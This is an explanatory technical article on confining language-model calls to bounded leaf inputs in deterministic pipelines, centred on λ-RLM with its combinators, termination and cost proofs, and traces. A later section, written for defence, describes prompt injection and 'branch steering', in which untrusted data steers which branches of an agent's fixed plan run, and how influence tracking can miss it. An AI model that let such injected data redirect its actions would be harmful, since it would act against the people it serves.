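# Confining neural model calls to bounded leaf inputs in otherwise deterministic pipelines

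## The principle and the terms needed to state it

Many programs now combine ordinary code with a language model. Ordinary code usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same data, while a model's answers can vary. One way to build such a program is to let fixed code control every step and call the model only at the leaves, the subtasks that are not divided further, each time on a text of limited size. The aim is to confine any remaining uncertainty to a few small, known places. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) states this design most directly. It introduces λ-RLM, a system for answering questions about very long texts.

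### Model calls, steps and call trees

Vassar's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, defines a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and generates text by sampling possible next words. A model call is one request, with one input text and one output text. During the call, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks a token according to those probabilities. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because the software samples tokens, two calls with the same input can produce different outputs. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the software take the most probable token every time. In theory this removes chance, but according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial services still do not behave deterministically.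 Every model also has a context window, which is the longest text it can take in at once.

A pipeline is a program that passes data through a series of steps. Steps can call other steps, and the call tree is a diagram of which step calls which, with the main program at the root. A leaf is a step that calls no other step, though writers on these systems mostly use the word for leaves where the program calls a model. Control flow is the set of decisions about which step runs next, how often, and when to stop. The orchestrator is the fixed code or model that makes those decisions.

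A step is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Sorting a list is deterministic, and so is cutting a text every 5,000 characters. Downloading a live web page is not, because the page may have changed since the last run.

### One task and three places for the model

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the small example task of fetching eight web pages, summarising each one, and writing a report.

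The model can be the orchestrator. The program gives it the goal and a list of tools. The model then names an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model declares the report finished. Most popular frameworks for agents (programs in which a model chooses actions and uses tools) work this way. Qi and colleagues sketch failures in which the model fetches the first page twice, misses the fifth, or stops too early. Runs can also differ when nothing goes wrong. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), which compares two ways to run the translation of old business software, notes that a model orchestrator determines the order of steps by generating text, so identical inputs may produce different sequences.

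The model can also write the program that then runs, such as a script that loops over the eight addresses. A lot then depends on how often it writes code. In the recursive language model, the older design that λ-RLM replaces, the model writes a snippet of code, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output and writes the next snippet. As Roy and colleagues describe it, this continues with no fixed limit until the model marks a result as final. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a script once, and after a set of tests the same script is used for every later run. If the script skipped the fifth page and the tests missed the error, every run would skip that page.

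In the remaining arrangement people write the loop, and the model only summarises:

```
summaries = []
for url in eight_urls:
    page = fetch(url)
    summaries.append(summarise(page))   # the only model call
report = join(summaries)
```

This loop runs eight times whatever the model returns. If the model misreads page five, the report contains a bad summary of page five. Someone who wants connected prose instead of eight summaries under headings can add a ninth call that reads all the summaries. That call is also a leaf, and its input stays bounded as long as the code caps the length of each summary. With a cap of 200 words, the ninth call reads at most 1,600 words plus its instructions.

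### The four claims

The principle asks for more than a loop written by people. The description that Roy and colleagues give of λ-RLM contains four separate claims:

1. The program calls the model only at the leaves of the call tree.
2. Each leaf input is bounded, which means that it has a maximum size and that this maximum stands before the run starts.
3. All other steps are deterministic and pre-verified, which means that someone checked them before the run.
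4. The model is therefore the only source of uncertainty.

The first claim concerns position. A model at a leaf answers a question and has no say in what happens next.

The second claim concerns the size of the input, and there are two reasons for it. A text longer than the context window does not fit into a call. Roy and colleagues also assume that accuracy falls as the input grows, even when it fits, an effect they call context rot. If one of the eight pages were as long as a novel, the second claim would no longer hold for the loop above, and its author would have to add code that cuts the page into pieces, sends each piece to the model, and merges the answers.

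The third claim uses the word "pre-verified", which people apply to checks of very different strength. λ-RLM consists of combinators, small general-purpose functions such as split, map and reduce that are assembled into larger programs. Roy and colleagues call them pre-verified, but in their proofs they assume that every combinator other than the model call always finishes and behaves deterministically. Trooskens and colleagues list four checks: a scan for security holes, a check of syntax and types, a trial run in an isolated environment, and a comparison of the outputs with known correct answers. Passing these checks is evidence that the code works on the cases somebody thought of, but it doesn't prove that the code works on all cases.

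The other three claims are supposed to support the fourth, which Roy and colleagues state without qualification: "The LLM is the only source of uncertainty."

A system can satisfy only some of these claims. In the programs of Qi and colleagues, the code may prompt the model to choose the next stage and branch on the reply, so a sampled answer selects among branches that people wrote. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) describes a workflow language that also permits this but makes it visible. Workflow authors write `derive` for a deterministic computation and `infer` for a model's judgement, and an inferred value may influence later branches that the author has declared. Trooskens and colleagues bound their model calls with a schema, a fixed description of the fields and types that an answer must have. This restricts the form of the output, whereas the second claim is about the size of the input.

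### Where the idea came from

Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. A pure function returns the same result for the same arguments and changes nothing outside itself, so it is easy to test. But a useful program has to read files and print results, and those are side effects. *Tackling the Awkward Squad* (Peyton Jones, 2001), a set of lecture notes on the programming language Haskell, describes an early remedy that kept the program pure and put all the reading and writing into a wrapper around it. *Imperative functional programming* (Peyton Jones and Wadler, 1993) presented the remedy that prevailed, which marks effects by type. In Haskell, an action that reads one character from the keyboard has the type `IO`. An action that reads a whole line uses the first one repeatedly, so it also has the type `IO`, and so does any action that uses that one. Similarly, a report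 made from eight sampled summaries is itself sampled, even if the code that joins them is deterministic.

Outside Haskell, programmers get much of the benefit by discipline alone. The Destroy All Software screencast *functional core imperative shell* shows a Twitter client with a pure core that manages tweets and timelines and a thin outer layer that handles the network, the database and the screen. Tests of the core need no fake network or database. The leaf principle keeps this separation but puts the predictable code on the outside and the unpredictable part in the leaves.

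Such designs used neural networks before language models became common. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to read images of single digits and left the addition to a logical rule written by hand. Because the network reads one digit at a time, the system could add numbers of several digits with no further training. DeepProbLog also carries the network's probabilities through the rule, so each sum has a probability. A pipeline that passes on only a sampled text loses that probability.

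*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses networks for more of the work. Its system answers questions about pictures of simple solids. Networks turn the picture into a table of objects and the question into a short program, which an otherwise deterministic executor runs on the table. The system reached 99.8% accuracy on the CLEVR benchmark. Because a network writes the program, control flow comes from a learned model. The executor also picks an answer at random when two neighbouring steps of a generated program do not fit together.

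Language models made the pattern easy to apply to plain English. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate a planning puzzle, such as how to restack five blocks, into a formal language. A conventional planner then searched for a solution, and GPT-4 translated the plan back. A human expert supplied the rules of each domain. On 20 block-stacking problems, this method found the shortest plan 90% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4 planning by itself (30% if longer but correct plans count). However, the planner could solve only the problem GPT-4 gave it. Without a worked example showing GPT-4 how to write the formal description, the success rate was zero in all seven domains. In one of these attempts, GPT-4 invented a term and omitted the fact that a block was on the table.

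A month later, Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2023) generalized the idea in *Large Language Model Programs*. The program keeps track of where the task stands, and each call to the model contains only what that step needs. They chose this design because instructions for different steps interfere with each other when they share a prompt, and because a developer can test a small step alone. Such a test led them to replace the step that finds relevant paragraphs for a question. When they asked the model whether a paragraph was relevant, it was right 53% of the time, close to chance. The new version ranked 100 paragraphs by the probability the model assigned to the question after reading each one, and it put a correct paragraph first 79% of the time.

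Proposals from 2025 and 2026 go further in this direction, mostly in reaction to agents. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, have experts write a procedure as source code that calls the model for bounded sub-tasks, such as reading an error log, but never to choose the path. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) observes that an agent in a bounded workflow keeps meeting the same situations. Its method uses the workflow's own data to compute a table of the best decision for each situation once, and calls the model only for situations the table does not cover. In a telecom support test, this method brought a small open model within one task of a frontier model, with 93% fewer model calls. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, are more permissive and let the model's work vary within fixed limits. They define in advance the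 properties the result must have and when the work may end, so that people or programs can check a result before it becomes part of a project's official state.

### Why control decisions should not be sampled

Qiu and colleagues give three reasons for taking control flow away from the model. First, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous. "Check eligibility for a refund" can mean several things, while a condition in code that tests whether memory use exceeds 90% has one meaning. Second, the model's next action is sampled, so nobody can predict the path it will take. Third, small mistakes early in a task grow into larger ones later. They also note that a travel planner may repeat a restaurant even when its prompt forbids it, whereas a line of code that rejects any restaurant already on the list prevents repeats.

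Trooskens and colleagues argue that many business processes need intelligence mainly when someone designs them, so paying for a model to rethink the process on every transaction is wasteful. Fixed code also lets an auditor trace each decision to a particular line. Fewer and narrower model calls leave fewer openings for prompt injection, in which the model follows text inside the data as an instruction.

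Qi and colleagues make the most ambitious argument. They hold that a model in the orchestrator's seat is a "category error", a mismatch between the kind of work and the kind of machine, and that no better prompt or stronger model will cure it. The argument has these premises:

- A workflow contains two kinds of step. Looping, branching and sequencing are correct only if they happen exactly as specified. Summarising, interpreting and judging have no single correct output.
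- Programming languages already carry out loops, branches and sequences perfectly, whatever the length of the input or the difficulty of the task.
- Every output of a language model is a sample from a probability distribution, and that includes the outputs that say what to do next.
- Each sampled decision has some chance of being wrong, so the chance of a fully correct run shrinks as the number of decisions grows. A stronger model lowers the error per decision without stopping the accumulation.

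From these they conclude that the only way to guarantee that a loop runs eight times is to write the loop.

A rough calculation illustrates the last premise. In the eight-page task, a model orchestrator makes at least 17 choices: eight fetches, eight summaries and the report. If each choice is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 17 are right in about 84% of runs. At 99.9% accuracy per choice, that rises to 98%. But with 800 pages, the more accurate model makes 1,601 choices, and all of them are right in only 20% of runs.

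The calculation treats every wrong choice as final, but an agent might notice its mistake and try again. Qi and colleagues reply that the decision to retry is itself sampled, and they answer other proposed repairs in the same way. Forcing the model to state its next step in a valid format guarantees the format but does not make the choice any more reliable. If the model writes a complete plan first, the plan is sampled instead, and the program will carry it out even if it is wrong.

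They limit the argument to workflows whose structure is known in advance. They accept that a model may be the better orchestrator for brainstorming or for research without set stages.

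## A worked system, step by step: λ-RLM

λ-RLM is a rebuilt version of the Recursive Language Model, or RLM, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed for questions about texts too long for a model's context window. An RLM does not put the long text into the model's input. It stores the text as a variable in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), an interactive session that runs each piece of code as it arrives and keeps the variables for the next piece. At first the model gets only a description of the variable: its length, its opening characters and how to reach the rest. It then writes code that looks at parts of the text, cuts it up and sends the pieces to further model calls.

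### The open loop

In outline, the whole system is this loop:

```
history = [description of the text]
while True:
    code = model(history)
    state, output = run(code)
    history = history + code + shortened output
    if state contains Final:
        return state.Final
```

Only a shortened version of the output goes back into the history, so the long text never fills the context window. The model's code can itself call a model, so a few lines of Python can make a separate call for each of a thousand slices. Zhang and colleagues ran RLMs this way on collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, using GPT-5, whose window held 272,000. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) still uses this design, with an RLM prompt for one block of code per turn and software that cuts off each block's printed output after 20,000 characters.

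Nothing in the loop limits what the code does or when the model sets `Final`. Zhang and colleagues are frank about the results:

- The code may not run. Qwen3-Coder, the large open model in their tests, made syntax errors in many more runs than GPT-5. When they let its sub-calls start loops of their own, the errors spread to those loops too, and its average results got worse.
- The model may make far too many calls. Until they added a warning to its prompt, Qwen3-Coder launched thousands of calls for basic tasks.
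- The model may mark the wrong thing as its answer. It has to put a special tag around the final answer, and sometimes it tagged its plan instead. In a batch of Qwen3-Coder runs collected as training data, 16% of turns misused the tag for a typed answer and 13% misused the one for a stored variable.
- Costs are hard to predict. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct call to the same model, but a few very long runs pushed the average above it.

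In one run with Qwen3-Coder, the text held 787 quiz questions, each with a user ID, and the task was to list all pairs of users who had both asked certain kinds of question. In its first turn, the model labelled the questions in batches, found 131 users who qualified, formed every pair in code and stored the list. This list was correct if the labels were right, but the model's attempt to return it failed. The model then checked the list, printed statistics about it and redid the classification several times. Finally, it typed out a new answer without using the stored list, and the new answer was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

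Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* that this whole family of systems has trouble determining when to stop. When a loop's only memory is a running text, it has no state that can be inspected to see whether open questions remain, so developers use a maximum number of steps, a token budget or the model's own report of its confidence. A fixed number of steps is too many for easy questions and too few for hard ones, and self-reported confidence is least reliable on the hardest questions. Guha and colleagues propose that the system keep a graph of claims and open questions, and stop when tidying the graph before reading the next piece of evidence gives nearly the same result as tidying it afterwards. They add that this test does not guarantee a correct answer.

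λ-RLM avoids the question of when there is enough evidence. It stops when it has gone through the text.

### The combinators

Roy and colleagues keep the REPL and the stored text, but the model no longer writes code. Every program in λ-RLM is built from a short list of combinators, and only the last one involves a model:

| Combinator | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | text, number → [text] | cuts a text into k consecutive pieces |
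| PEEK | text, two positions → text | returns the stretch between the positions |
| MAP | (a → b), [a] → [b] | applies a function to every item of a list |
| FILTER | (a → yes/no), [a] → [a] | keeps the items that pass a test |
| REDUCE | (b, b → b), [b] → b | merges a list into one value, two items at a time |
| CONCAT | [text] → text | joins texts end to end |
| CROSS | [a], [b] → [(a, b)] | forms every pair from two lists |
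| M | text → text | calls the model |

A combinator's type describes its inputs and output. [a] means a list of items of type a, and a → b means a function that turns an a into a b. Types rule out some mistakes before anything runs, such as passing a whole list to a function that takes a single text. They don't check the content of a model's reply, because M's output has type text whether it is a table of counts or an apology.

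Roy and colleagues chose these functions to cover the usual patterns in long-text tasks, and they expect others to add more for other kinds of work.

### The recursive definition

From these parts they assemble one program, which looks like this in ordinary notation:

```
solve(P):
    if length(P) <= τ:
        return M(P)
    pieces  = SPLIT(P, k)
    answers = MAP(solve, pieces)
    return REDUCE(merge, answers)
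```

The leaf threshold τ (tau) is the greatest length at which a text goes straight to the model. SPLIT divides a longer text into k pieces, `solve` handles each piece in the same way, and a composition operator, here called `merge`, combines the answers. For a counting task, `merge` adds the counts. In practice the code places each piece inside a prompt template, so τ has to leave room in the context window for the instructions and the reply.

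The paper's title comes from the way it writes `solve`. The λ-calculus is a minimal formal language in which every program is a function and functions have no names. The program above calls itself by name, so it needs a different form there. The trick is to write a recipe for a single step and let it take the solver as an input. Roy and colleagues illustrate this with the factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n:

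```
G(f)(n) = 1             if n = 0
          n × f(n − 1)  otherwise
```

G never calls itself. It needs some function f that already works for smaller numbers, and a fixed-point combinator supplies one. This is a function `fix` with the property that `fix(G) = G(fix(G))`, so `fix(G)` is the recipe with the finished solver already plugged in. Given 3, it computes 3 × `fix(G)`(2), then 3 × 2 × `fix(G)`(1), and so on down to 0, where the recipe returns 1 and the result is 6. The Y-combinator is one way to write `fix` using nothing but nameless functions:

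```
Y = λf. (λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x))
```

The recursion comes from `x x`, which applies a function to a copy of itself. λ-RLM uses the same construction with a different function, which takes an f that can solve the task on smaller texts and uses it to solve the task on the current text.

Roy and colleagues credit the fixed-point combinator with preventing both reference errors and runs that never end. The claim about reference errors is fair, since the model no longer has to keep track of function names, but the combinator does not guarantee that a program stops. For example, Y applied to the function that returns its input unchanged runs forever. λ-RLM stops because it tests the input's length and splits it, and an ordinary recursive Python function with the same two steps would stop just as reliably. The λ-calculus is a clean way to write the program, but the guarantees do not depend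 on it.

### The phases of a run

A run has five phases:

1. Setup. The REPL stores the text, loads the combinators and registers the model as a function that the program can call.
2. Task detection. Code reads the length of the text and its first 500 characters. The model then picks a task type from a menu of six: search, classify, aggregate, pairwise, summarise or multi-hop search (which gathers evidence from several documents).
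3. Dispatch. If the text fits into the context window, one model call answers the question and the run is over.
4. Planning. Otherwise the planner, a routine that uses no model, looks up the steps and the composition operator for the task type. It chooses k and τ, works out how many levels of splitting the text needs, and estimates the cost.
5. Execution. The system builds `solve` with these values and runs it once.

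The plans differ by task type. For an aggregate task, the program splits the text, calls the model on each piece and merges the results. For a search, it first reads the start of each piece and drops those that look irrelevant, which saves model calls. Summaries and multi-hop searches end with a model call that writes the answer from the collected parts. That call is not at a leaf, and neither is the one that detects the task type. Roy and colleagues also give two rules for choosing k that contradict each other.

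### The printed trace

Roy and colleagues follow one run from start to finish. The input text contains 1,000 quiz questions in 131,000 tokens, and the model's context window holds 32,000. Each question belongs to one of six categories, but the text does not include the category labels. The task is to determine whether "numeric value" or "description and abstract concept" is the more common category.

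The first model call picks the type "aggregate". The planner then sets k = 5 and τ = 26,000, with one level of splitting and a composition operator called MERGECOUNTS. Before any leaf call, it estimates six model calls and a cost of 5 × $0.03 + $0.02 = $0.17.

SPLIT cuts the text into five pieces, and the model receives each piece with an instruction to count the categories. It counts 45 descriptions and 52 numeric values in the first piece, and 33 and 42 in the last. MERGECOUNTS adds the five replies, for a total of 200 descriptions and 240 numeric values. The program correctly returns that descriptions are less common. The run took six calls and cost $0.17, as planned.

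With 1,000 questions split into five pieces, each leaf call has to classify about 200 questions and count them in one reply. The code receives only the totals, so it cannot detect a miscount.

Roy and colleagues contrast this with an RLM run that cost $1.12 and ended with a wrong answer. They call it the "same task", but it is the run described above, in which the model had to list pairs of users from a text of 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also print a run that compares the same two categories as the λ-RLM trace. It cost $0.38 and its answer was right, although the counting code they show stops after 1,000 of the 3,182 questions in the text. λ-RLM was also correct and cost a little under half as much. Even this comparison is rough, because Roy and colleagues do not name the model behind their trace, and prices differ a lot between models.

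### Why every run ends

The paper's first theorem is that `solve` finishes on every finite text. The proof assumes that the model finishes within a bounded time on any input that fits its window, and that every other combinator is deterministic and total (it always returns a result). It also assumes that k ≥ 2 and that τ does not exceed the window.

Suppose `solve` receives a text of n tokens. If n is at most τ, `solve` makes one model call, which finishes by the first assumption. If n is larger, SPLIT returns k pieces of about n/k tokens each, rounded up. Since k is at least 2, each piece is shorter than the text it came from. `solve` then treats each piece in the same way, so the pieces get shorter with each split. Lengths are whole numbers, so they cannot keep falling forever, and every branch eventually reaches a piece of at most τ tokens. Once all the pieces have answers, REDUCE merges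 the answers and finishes by the second assumption.

For example, with k = 5 and τ = 27,000, splitting reduces a million-token text to pieces of 200,000 tokens, then 40,000, then 8,000, and then stops. Roy and colleagues phrase the proof in terms of a rank, the number of splits a text still needs, which falls with every split.

The open loop has no quantity that must shrink, so the model can repeatedly write code that leaves the text as long as before. Zhang and colleagues point out that the context window limits a run to at most K/c turns, where K is the window's size in tokens and c is the number of tokens each turn adds to the history. But each turn can launch any number of calls. They also suggest a timeout for the rare very long runs. It is therefore easy to ensure that a run ends, but a timeout may stop it halfway through the text, whereas `solve` stops when it has handled every piece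 that the plan kept.

The assumptions are harder to meet in real software than they seem. The first fails whenever a model service hangs, so a working system needs a time limit on each call and a rule for what happens when the limit runs out. If the rule is to try again, the number of calls changes. The second fails if MERGECOUNTS crashes, so it must return something even when a leaf call returns an apology.

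### The number of calls and the cost

After one split there are k pieces, after two splits k², and after d splits k^d. The splitting stops at the smallest d for which pieces of n/k^d tokens are no longer than τ. That gives the depth, and with it the number of model calls N:

```
d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉
N = k^d + 1
```

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each leaf takes one call, and one more call detects the task. For the million-token text, d is 3 and N is 5³ + 1 = 126.

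Rounding up can add many leaf calls. The same text would need only 38 if it were cut directly into pieces of 27,000 tokens. The tree makes 125 calls on leaves of 8,000 tokens, because it can only multiply the number of pieces by five. The same effect occurs in the trace. A fifth of 131,000 is 26,200, slightly more than the printed threshold of 26,000, so the formula gives d = 2 and 26 calls if it is applied strictly. A threshold of 27,000 would give the six calls shown in the trace.

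The count relies on the same assumptions as the termination proof, plus two that the theorem doesn't state. No filter may drop pieces, since that would lower the number of calls, and ordinary code must do the merging. If the model does the merging, each merge adds at least one call, and the million-token example has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 merges.

The second theorem puts a price on the run. Write C(m) for the cost of a model call on m tokens, C⊕ for the cost of one merge, and T(n) for the cost of solving a text of n tokens. The cost of a text is k times the cost of one piece, plus one merge:

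```
T(n) = k · T(n/k) + C⊕
T(τ) = C(τ)
```

Applying the first line to its own right-hand side gives k² · T(n/k²) + (k + 1) · C⊕. After d rounds the result is

```
T(n) = k^d · T(n/k^d) + (1 + k + ... + k^(d−1)) · C⊕
```

The sum in brackets equals (k^d − 1)/(k − 1), the number of merges in the tree. Two further facts remove d from the formula. The pieces at the bottom have at most τ tokens, so each costs at most C(τ). This step uses a third assumption, that a longer input never costs less than a shorter one. And because rounding adds less than one level, k^d is at most nk/τ. Together these give the closed form:

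```
T(n) ≤ (nk/τ) · C(τ) + (nk − τ)/(τ(k − 1)) · C⊕
```

When code does the merging, C⊕ is zero and only the first term remains. For fixed k and τ, that term grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst case of rounding, in which the tree has almost k times as many leaves as the text needs. For the trace, it gives about 25.2 × $0.03, or $0.76, while the five leaf calls cost $0.15. The planner estimates the cost without using the bound. It multiplies the planned number of leaf calls by the price of one call, which gives $0.15 in the trace, and adds $0.02 for merging and task detection.

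The bound on dollar cost is weaker because the price of a call depends partly on the length of the reply, and Roy and colleagues use the expected length in their formula. If a model writes much longer replies than expected, the cost will exceed the bound. To guarantee a maximum cost, a developer would have to cap the length of each reply and use that cap in the formula.

None of these results concerns whether the answer is right. Every assumption would still hold if the model were replaced with a function that returned the same word for every prompt, so the run would still end, make the planned number of calls, and stay within the cost bound. Roy and colleagues deal with accuracy in a separate theorem, which needs further assumptions about how often the leaves and merges are correct.

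### Forming pairs in code

Questions about pairs show most clearly what fixed code can take over from the model. In one query, Zhang and colleagues ask for all pairs of users where each user has asked at least one question about an abbreviation or about a description or abstract concept. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of users. The 131 users who qualified in the failed run make 8,515 pairs, and checking each pair with the model would take as many calls.

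λ-RLM has a special plan for such tasks:

```
pieces = SPLIT(P, k)
labels = PARSE(CONCAT(MAP(label_with_model, pieces)))
Q      = FILTER(condition, labels)
pairs  = every (i, j) with i and j in Q and i < j
```

The model only labels the questions, so the number of calls grows with the length of the text, not with the number of pairs. PARSE, a helper outside the table of combinators, extracts the labels from the model's replies. The code then selects the users who meet the condition and forms every pair without calling the model again. The test i < j puts the lower ID first and prevents duplicates, as the query requires.

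Qwen3-Coder had written essentially the same program by itself in the first turn of its $1.12 run. The program labelled the questions with model calls, then filtered the users and formed the pairs in code, but it lacked a fixed last line that returned the list.

However, the plan applies one condition to both members of a pair, and 10 of the 20 pair queries set a different condition for each. One asks for pairs in which one user has at least two questions with a numeric answer, while the other has at least one about a location and at least one about a human being. A single FILTER cannot express that, but two FILTERs followed by CROSS could, with a little extra code to put the lower ID first and remove duplicates. The parts are all in the library, but someone has to write that plan before the run, whereas in the open loop the model can write it when the question comes up.

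## Is the model call really the only source of uncertainty?

Roy and colleagues write that the model is the only source of uncertainty in λ-RLM. "Uncertainty" can mean that a step may give different results on different runs, or that nobody knows whether its result is right, even if it is the same every time. Fixed code removes much of the first kind but not the second, because a program with a bug can return the same wrong answer on every run.

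### Model calls outside the leaves

λ-RLM also calls the model outside the leaves, once to pick the task type and, for summaries and multi-hop searches, once more to write the final answer. Roy and colleagues say in their introduction that λ-RLM uses the model "only at the leaves of the recursion", but their appendix also allows for "explicitly specified synthesis steps".

Neither of these calls passes work to another step, so both would still be at the end of a branch in a diagram of the whole program. Their position matters less than how the program uses the first call's answer and how long the last call's input can get.

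The model picks the task type after seeing only 500 characters, about a thousandth of a text of 131,000 tokens. If the question comes after the documents, the excerpt doesn't even include it. Yet the model's choice determines the whole plan. If the model picked "search" for the counting task in the printed trace, the program would drop pieces that looked irrelevant and return the best single answer instead of a total, even though every later step worked as designed. When Roy and colleagues forced the type "classify" on counting tasks of this kind, accuracy fell by 7 points.

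The damage has a limit, because the model can only choose among six plans that people wrote. A developer can compute how many calls each plan requires before the run and budget for the largest number.

The input to the final call is harder to bound. The leaf threshold τ limits the input to each leaf call, but not the combined length of the outputs. The million-token text from the earlier example has 125 leaves. If each leaf's summary is 300 tokens long, the joined summaries come to 37,500 tokens, which is too long for a model with a 32,000-token window. The termination proof assumes that the model finishes on inputs that fit into its window, so it doesn't cover this call. Roy and colleagues also define a composition operator as a deterministic function, but their operator for summaries contains a model call.

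A developer can fix this by capping the length of each answer and merging a few answers at a time. If the program merges five summaries at once, no merge call receives more than 1,500 tokens plus instructions, but the program has to make 31 merge calls instead of one.

### When code branches on a leaf's answer

The choice of a task type is one case of a general pattern. Code branches on a leaf's answer when that answer determines which step runs next, how often a step runs, or when the program stops. The leaf then has a share of control, limited to the branches that someone wrote in advance. For example:

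```
urgent = model("Is this letter urgent? Answer yes or no.", letter)
if urgent == "yes":
    wake_engineer(letter)
else:
    archive(letter)
```

The model cannot delete the letter, because no branch does that, but its answer determines whether an engineer gets a phone call at night. Ten yes/no branches in a row give 1,024 possible routes through the program, and the people who wrote the branches have probably not tested every route. A loop that repeats until the model approves a draft gives the model even more control, because the number of rounds is unlimited unless the code caps it.

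Model output can affect which steps a pipeline runs, even if the model never picks a tool or decides to retry. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* describes one such pipeline, ATLAS, a translation system with a fixed order of stages. The paper states that the model's variation "never affects execution control", but ATLAS branches on whether files changed, which can depend on what the model wrote. ATLAS also tries several methods for applying an edit, in a fixed order, until one succeeds, and the model's text can affect which one does. Two runs on the same COBOL program can therefore go through different steps.

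In computer security, noninterference is a precise definition of what it means for one thing to have no influence on another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of it, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, for a small formal language for agent programs. The definition covers pairs of inputs that differ only in parts that should have no influence, such as the text of an untrusted web page. Because a model samples its answers, comparing single runs would prove little, so the definition compares the probabilities of everything an observer can see. These must be the same for both inputs, except that the program may finish on one input and not on the other.

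We can test leaves in a similar way, by replacing a leaf's answer with a different one and checking whether the sequence of steps changes. It changes in the letter program but not in the loop that summarises eight web pages.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the stricter property to a multi-agent version of CaMeL, a security design that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data. The plan itself is safe from that data, but the system still fails the noninterference test. Untrusted data can steer execution among the branches of the plan and so change what the outside world sees. The paper's name for this is "branch steering". It also repeats a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's software for tracking such influence can miss some of it. A short program shows how this can happen:

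```
approved = False
if model_answer == "yes":
    approved = True
```

If the model answers "no", the assignment inside the branch never runs. Software that tracks only executed assignments will treat `approved` as independent of the model, even though the variable is still `False` only because the model did not answer "yes".

Some of these branches don't need a safeguard. Mandl and colleagues call two results process-equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. Two versions of a program can differ line by line and still be process-equivalent if they pass the same tests and keep the same interfaces. A pipeline doesn't need a check after every model call when the possible answers lead to equivalent results. But a check at the end comes too late if a branch has already sent an email or deleted a file. A database can often undo a half-finished change. A workflow spread over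 several services usually can't, so developers have to write compensating steps in advance, such as a refund for a payment. If no compensating step exists for an action, the check has to come before it.

### Tools, time limits and the task itself

A program that never branches on a model's answer can still vary between runs if it reads web pages, databases or search results, because these change. λ-RLM avoids this problem because it loads the text once, at the start, and reads nothing else.

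The pipeline cannot avoid slow or failed calls. Suppose each model call has a 1% chance of exceeding its time limit, independently of the others. A run with 126 calls then has a 72% chance of at least one timeout. Retrying adds calls to the plan, and skipping the piece of input leaves its counts out of the total.

*Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) describes an agent system with deterministic rules for recovering from tool failures. When a tool call fails, the system retries the step if a recovery rule applies. Failures that require rethinking the plan go to an optional repair stage. Whether a tool fails at a given moment is not deterministic, so two runs can take different paths even if every model answer is the same.

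Parallel execution can also make the output vary. Programs often run many leaf calls at once to save time, and the calls finish in an unpredictable order. Code that joins the answers in the order they arrive will produce different texts from identical answers.

The task itself can also be ambiguous. "How many customers complained?" could mean the number of complaints or the number of people who made them. A programmer has to pick one reading and write it into the code. The program then applies that reading every time, so comparing repeated runs won't expose the ambiguity.

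### Five meanings of "pre-verified"

Fixed code confines uncertainty to the model only if the code is correct. The word "pre-verified" suggests that it is, but the word can mean at least five things. The table applies each meaning to a function like MERGECOUNTS, which adds up the counts from the leaf answers.

| Meaning | For a function that adds counts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It always returns a result | It returns a total even if one leaf answer is an apology | The total may be meaningless |
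| It is deterministic | The same leaf answers give the same total | The total may be wrong every time |
| Someone tested it | It gave the right total on the examples someone tried | A number in a new format, such as "1,024", may break it |
| Someone proved that it meets a specification | For every list of well-formed counts, the result is their sum | The question may not call for a sum |
| It suits the task | A sum answers the question | The model may have miscounted |

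A proof that the function is correct does not show that it suits the task. If the task is to count different users, a function proven to sum correctly would still give the wrong answer, because a user who appears in two pieces counts twice.

Roy and colleagues assume only the first two of these five properties. Their accuracy theorem represents everything else that can go wrong in a merge with a single number, the probability that the merge preserves a correct answer. They give no method for measuring it.

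### Checking the planner and the filter

The planner and filter in λ-RLM are ordinary code and formulas, so anyone can check them by hand. Three such checks reveal problems not caused by the model.

The first concerns k, the number of pieces in each split. Roy and colleagues have a theorem on the cheapest k, which they derive from the cost bound in their second theorem. They assume that merging k answers costs c·k, and rewrite the bound as

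```
bound(k) = (k²(α + β) − k(α + γ)) / (k − 1)

α = n · C(τ)/τ     β = c · n/τ     γ = c
```

Here n and C(τ) mean the same as in the cost bound. Setting the derivative to zero puts the lowest point at

```
k = 1 + √(1 − (α + γ)/(α + β))
```

This lies between 1 and 2, and the bound rises from there. Since k must be a whole number of at least 2, the theorem gives k = 2.

The algebra is correct, but it finds the k with the lowest upper bound on cost, which need not be the k with the lowest cost. For the 131,000-token text in the trace and a threshold of 27,000, the program has to split three times with k = 2, which makes 8 leaf calls and 7 merges of two answers each. With k = 5, it splits once and makes 5 leaf calls and one merge of five answers. The leaves contain the same amount of text in total, but k = 5 costs less because it produces three fewer leaf replies and merging costs 5c instead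 of 14c.

The planner does not use the theorem anyway. It starts from a different rule:

```
k = ⌈√(n · c_in / c⊕)⌉
```

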